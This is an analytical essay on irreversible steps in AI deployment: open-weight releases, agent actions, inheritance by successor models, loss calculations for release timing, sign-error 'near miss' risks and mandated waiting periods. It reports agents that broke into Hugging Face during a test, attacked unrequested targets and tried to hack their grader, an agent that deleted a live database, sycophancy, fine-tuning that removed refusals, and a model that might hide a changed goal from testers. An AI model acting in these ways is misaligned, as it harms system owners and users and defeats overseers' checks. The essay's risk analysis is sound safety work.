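A rollback ends the harm only if the developer still controls everything the fault has reached. By the time of the rollback, other people may have copies of the faulty version, an agent may have acted on someone else's computers, a newer model may have learned from the faulty one, or users may have made decisions they can't undo.

### Harm that outlasts the correction

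OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain the two models, whose weights anyone can download, to ignore their safety rules. OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. It could publish a corrected version, which many customers would install, but some would keep the old file because they hadn't heard about the fault or because they found the fault useful.

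Suppose a fault does one unit of harm a day and the developer corrects it after ten days. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, L, the harm done by a fault that gets through, is 10. If the weights are public and 30% of use stays on the old version for two years after the correction, L is 10 + 0.3 × 730 = 229. That share could be close to 100% if the fault helps criminals, since they have no reason to update.

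When GPT-4o flattered its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. Once a model's weights are published, whoever runs each copy decides whether to make such a change. The change may also work less well. OpenAI reports that a system prompt may protect its open-weight model gpt-oss less effectively than o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are messages written to get around a model's safety training. Customers can retrain their own copies to resist the jailbreaks they encounter.

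An agent's actions can be just as hard to undo. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the grader that scored them. Even after the agents are switched off, the owner of the system they broke into has to find out what they read or changed, and cannot recall data that has already left it.

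This incident happened during a test, so a developer can do irreversible harm without releasing anything. Some actions look final but can be reversed. Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database, but a rollback restored the data. No rollback exists for a disclosed password or an email that somebody has read.

A successor model can also inherit a fault, as GPT-5.5 inherited the goblin habit. Developers can usually fix this by cleaning the data and training again, but this gets harder with each generation. Fixing the fault would be harder still if the faulty model had written some of the next model's training code, because engineers would have to check that code as well as the data.

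Some harm to users is permanent, however quickly the developer acts. Someone who quits a job because a flattering chatbot praised the idea doesn't get the job back when the developer restores the previous model.

### OpenAI's postponed open-weight model

OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model in June 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it because of an unexpected research result, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, about a week before the new date, Altman postponed it again to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and did not set another date. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely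 over safety concerns* (2025).

OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. It did not say what it found in the extra weeks, so the case shows only that a company can move a launch date at the last moment, not that the delay prevented any harm.

OpenAI published the main test it used to decide whether to release the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how staff simulated an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. First they rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. Then they trained it further on biology and cybersecurity tasks.

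The retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly all the tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. In the simulated computer networks, neither model completed an attack without hints.

OpenAI also asked how much danger the model would add to what other open models already made possible. Two strong competitors, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the work, and the added danger looked smaller once they were included in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues caution against relying on this comparison alone, because successive releases could each add a little danger and together reach a dangerous level.

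Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. Some led to new tests, such as one of whether the model could correct laboratory procedures it could not have seen in training. When reviewers arrive a day before a launch, nobody has time to build the tests they recommend.

### Stages before the irreversible step

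A developer can put every reversible stage first and make the irreversible step last, but each of those stages leaves something out.

| Irreversible step | Stages that can come first | What they cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Offering the model only through the developer's servers; retraining it as an attacker would | Years of work by many attackers with better tools |
| Letting an agent act in outside systems | Tests on an imitation; then read-only access; then a person's approval for each action that cannot be undone | The full variety of real systems and people's reactions |
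| Training a successor | Keeping the model's output out of the training data until staff have checked it; a small trial run | Effects that appear only at full scale |
| Giving advice that people act on | Simulated conversations; then a small group of users | Long-term effects, and harms too rare to appear in a small group |

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their simulated attack may have underestimated the danger. They had many training problems on breaking codes but no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools, although other research has found that more elaborate ones help. They also did not restore the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, as a real attacker might.

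An attacker with a private copy can also make unlimited attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts against a live system would probably attract attention, but an attacker could search public code for flaws on their own computer without being noticed. A trial on the developer's servers cannot fully reproduce these conditions, because the developer can limit each user's requests and close accounts.

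Testing an agent on an imitation network with no internet connection is safe, but the network may lack whatever would lead the agent to misbehave. Real connections make the test more informative but also give the agent a way out of it. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test, so developers need to check the barrier around a test before starting the agents, and repeat the check if they change the test's settings at the last minute.

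Late changes can also undo the value of earlier testing. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss with similar abilities to the one OpenAI released, which is reasonable if the remaining changes are minor. But if a team changes the reward after a test like this, it publishes a model that nobody has adversarially tested.

### Keeping the old version, releasing a late fix or waiting

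Suppose a team finds a fault in the version people already use and has a late fix ready. The numbers below are illustrative. Keeping the old version has an expected loss of 5. The fix has a 20% chance of containing a new fault (q = 0.2), the current checks would miss half of such faults (m = 0.5), and a missed fault would do 100 units of harm (L = 100). Delaying the fix for more testing adds a loss of 2, including harm from the old fault in the meantime, and lowers m to 0.1.

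| Option | Expected loss | If the release is irreversible (L = 100) | If rollback cuts L to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Release the fix now | 0.2 × 0.5 × L | 10 | 1 |
| Delay, test, then release | 2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × L | 4 | 2.2 |

If the team cannot undo the release, delay is the best choice and releasing the fix at once is the worst. Releasing at once becomes the best choice when the team can roll back quickly, even though the fix and the tests are the same.

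With these values of q and m, the team should release at once if L is below 25, delay for the extra tests if L is between 25 and 150, and keep the old version if L is above 150. Above 150, the risk remaining after the extra tests is larger than the harm from the known fault.

The team will not know these numbers accurately. Suppose it believes there is a 50% chance that L is 10, a 40% chance that it is 100 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. The average is 145, although there is a 90% chance that L is 100 or less. The expected loss is then 14.5 for releasing at once, 4.9 for delay and 5 for the old version. The 10% chance that L is 1,000 contributes more than two thirds of the average, and the team knows less about it than about the other two.

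Teams can also overestimate what a delay will achieve. In the irreversible case, delaying is better than keeping the old version only if the extra testing lowers m below 0.15. If testing lowers m only to 0.2, the loss from delaying is 6 and the team should keep the old version. Repeating the same tests may not lower m, as with the length limit in Claude Code. Before choosing a delay, the team should name the new tests it will run and the faults they could reveal.

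An error in q matters too. If the author was exhausted and the true value is 0.4, the loss is 20 from releasing at once and 6 from delaying, so it is better to keep the old version. The person who wrote the fix is poorly placed to estimate q, especially after several nights of little sleep.

The calculation changes if the known fault is itself serious. Delaying the fix lowers its risk from 10 to 2, so a delay is better than immediate release only if the old version does less than 8 units of harm in the meantime. At 5 units a week, it reaches that limit in about 11 days, and any longer delay is worse than releasing at once. The team should first look for a way to limit the known harm without the fix, such as switching off the faulty feature, because that can justify a longer delay.

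A first open-weight release is different because there may be no older version in use. In that case, a delay exposes nobody to a known fault, but it postpones the benefits. OpenAI argues that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out other systems. If a release moves from July to August, a clinic that could have used the model in July has to wait a month for it.

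Waiting also keeps open the choice of whether to publish, a benefit that the table leaves out. Publishing ends that choice because a release cannot be taken back. If the team expects to learn something important soon, such as the results of an outside review, it should be willing to wait even when the expected losses are about equal.

### When a nearly correct goal is worse than a wrong one

All of these options assume that a correction that brings a system closer to what people want also makes it less harmful if something goes wrong. Brian Tomasik questions this assumption in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, which considers a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world permanently. An AI with a goal unrelated to human values, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might destroy everything people care about, but one with an almost correct goal might fill the universe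 with minds that can suffer. Tomasik calls the second case a "near miss".

The simplest version is a reversed sign. Suppose a function V scores every possible future by how good it is for humanity, and the AI is meant to maximize V. If an error turns V into −V, the AI will seek the worst future. A more accurate description of what people value could make it better at doing so. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when the reward was reversed in an OpenAI experiment.

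In another version, the AI is told to create as many happy beings as possible but slightly misunderstands happiness, so it creates minds with severe mental illness. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than with a reversed sign, because the suffering would be a side effect rather than the aim.

Tomasik also gives an everyday example. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked the campaign's computer staff about a suspicious email. Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email" when he meant "illegitimate", and hackers then got into the chairman's account. Leaving out two letters did great harm, though a meaningless reply would have done none. A system prompt with a missing "not" could fail in the same way.

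The case for worrying about even very unlikely errors rests on an asymmetry. Suppose the future would normally contain a millionth of the greatest possible amount of suffering. An AI that correctly aims to prevent suffering can remove at most that millionth, while one with the sign reversed would create the full amount. If p is the chance of a reversal, the expected change in suffering, as a share of the maximum, is

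p × (1 − 10⁻⁶) − (1 − p) × 10⁻⁶ = p − 10⁻⁶

On these assumptions, giving the AI this goal does more harm than good if p is greater than one in a million. By contrast, reversing a goal to promote something rare but desirable, such as happiness, by itself loses only the small amount that would have existed anyway. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall.

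The same reasoning implies that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could raise the risk of a near miss as well as lower it. The risk would be almost zero with no such research, because nobody would be aiming at human values, and zero with perfect research. It must therefore peak somewhere in between, so the effect of more research depends on which side of the peak the field is on.

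There are good reasons to doubt that this danger is large. The worst case requires developers to describe human values almost perfectly, build a system that pursues them competently, and get only the sign wrong. The opposite of a poor description would probably be a strange future, not the worst possible one. Current chatbots also have no single function like V. Several reward signals and many other kinds of training shape their behaviour, so reversing one signal would leave the others pushing in different directions.

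Developers would probably also notice a reversed reward, because the model would start to behave badly while they could still stop it. This is less certain when the change comes near the end of training, because the model is already capable. It could pursue the wrong goal competently from the start, and if it were capable enough, it might hide the change from its testers. But it would also need a reason to do so, which a reversed reward does not automatically provide.

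It is also unclear whether near misses would be worse overall than unrelated goals. Tomasik, who has no firm view on which is more dangerous, points out that an AI with slightly wrong values might still avoid the worst kinds of pain, while nothing in a paperclip maker's goals would stop it from simulating suffering creatures if that helped it make paperclips. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that suffering on an astronomical scale is about as probable and as serious as human extinction, but that a superintelligent AI could also help prevent it.

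Nobody can estimate p from data, so a developer cannot use the argument to work out how large the risk is. The argument does justify precautions that take little effort in any system that might become powerful and permanent. Tomasik suggests basic sanity checks and having independent teams each specify the goal, so that a sign error by one team would show up as a disagreement. Independent teams would be less likely to catch a subtle misunderstanding of happiness, because they might all share it. The argument also implies that a late correction to such a system's goal needs full testing, even if everyone agrees that the new wording is closer to what they want.

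### Waiting periods before one model builds the next

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a mandatory wait before one step that would be hard to reverse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, opposes a general pause in AI development but argues for slowing it down, and outlines possible legislation. One part would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

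The wait would act as a soak period, giving people time to find a fault before it could affect a successor. How long they need is uncertain, but the errors that let Claude's reasoning reach the reward offer a rough guide. Anthropic disclosed a very small error in Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a much larger one two months later, then revised the figures again in August. A 14-day wait after the first disclosure would have ended long before Anthropic reported the larger error. A wait of 60 to 90 days might have been just long enough to catch the larger error, but not the August revision.

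Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for its own models. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference from Amodei's recommendation to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait later. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January to improve its safeguards, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

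Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate how much these measures would slow AI development.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that postponing training by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. All these figures are medians from wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international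 slowdown.

As Amodei words it, the rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A late reward change that made a model more flattering, or better at hiding its reasoning, might not make it more capable and so might not start a new wait. The earlier proposal by annawang would cover such a change, but harmless corrections would also restart the wait, which could discourage developers from making them.
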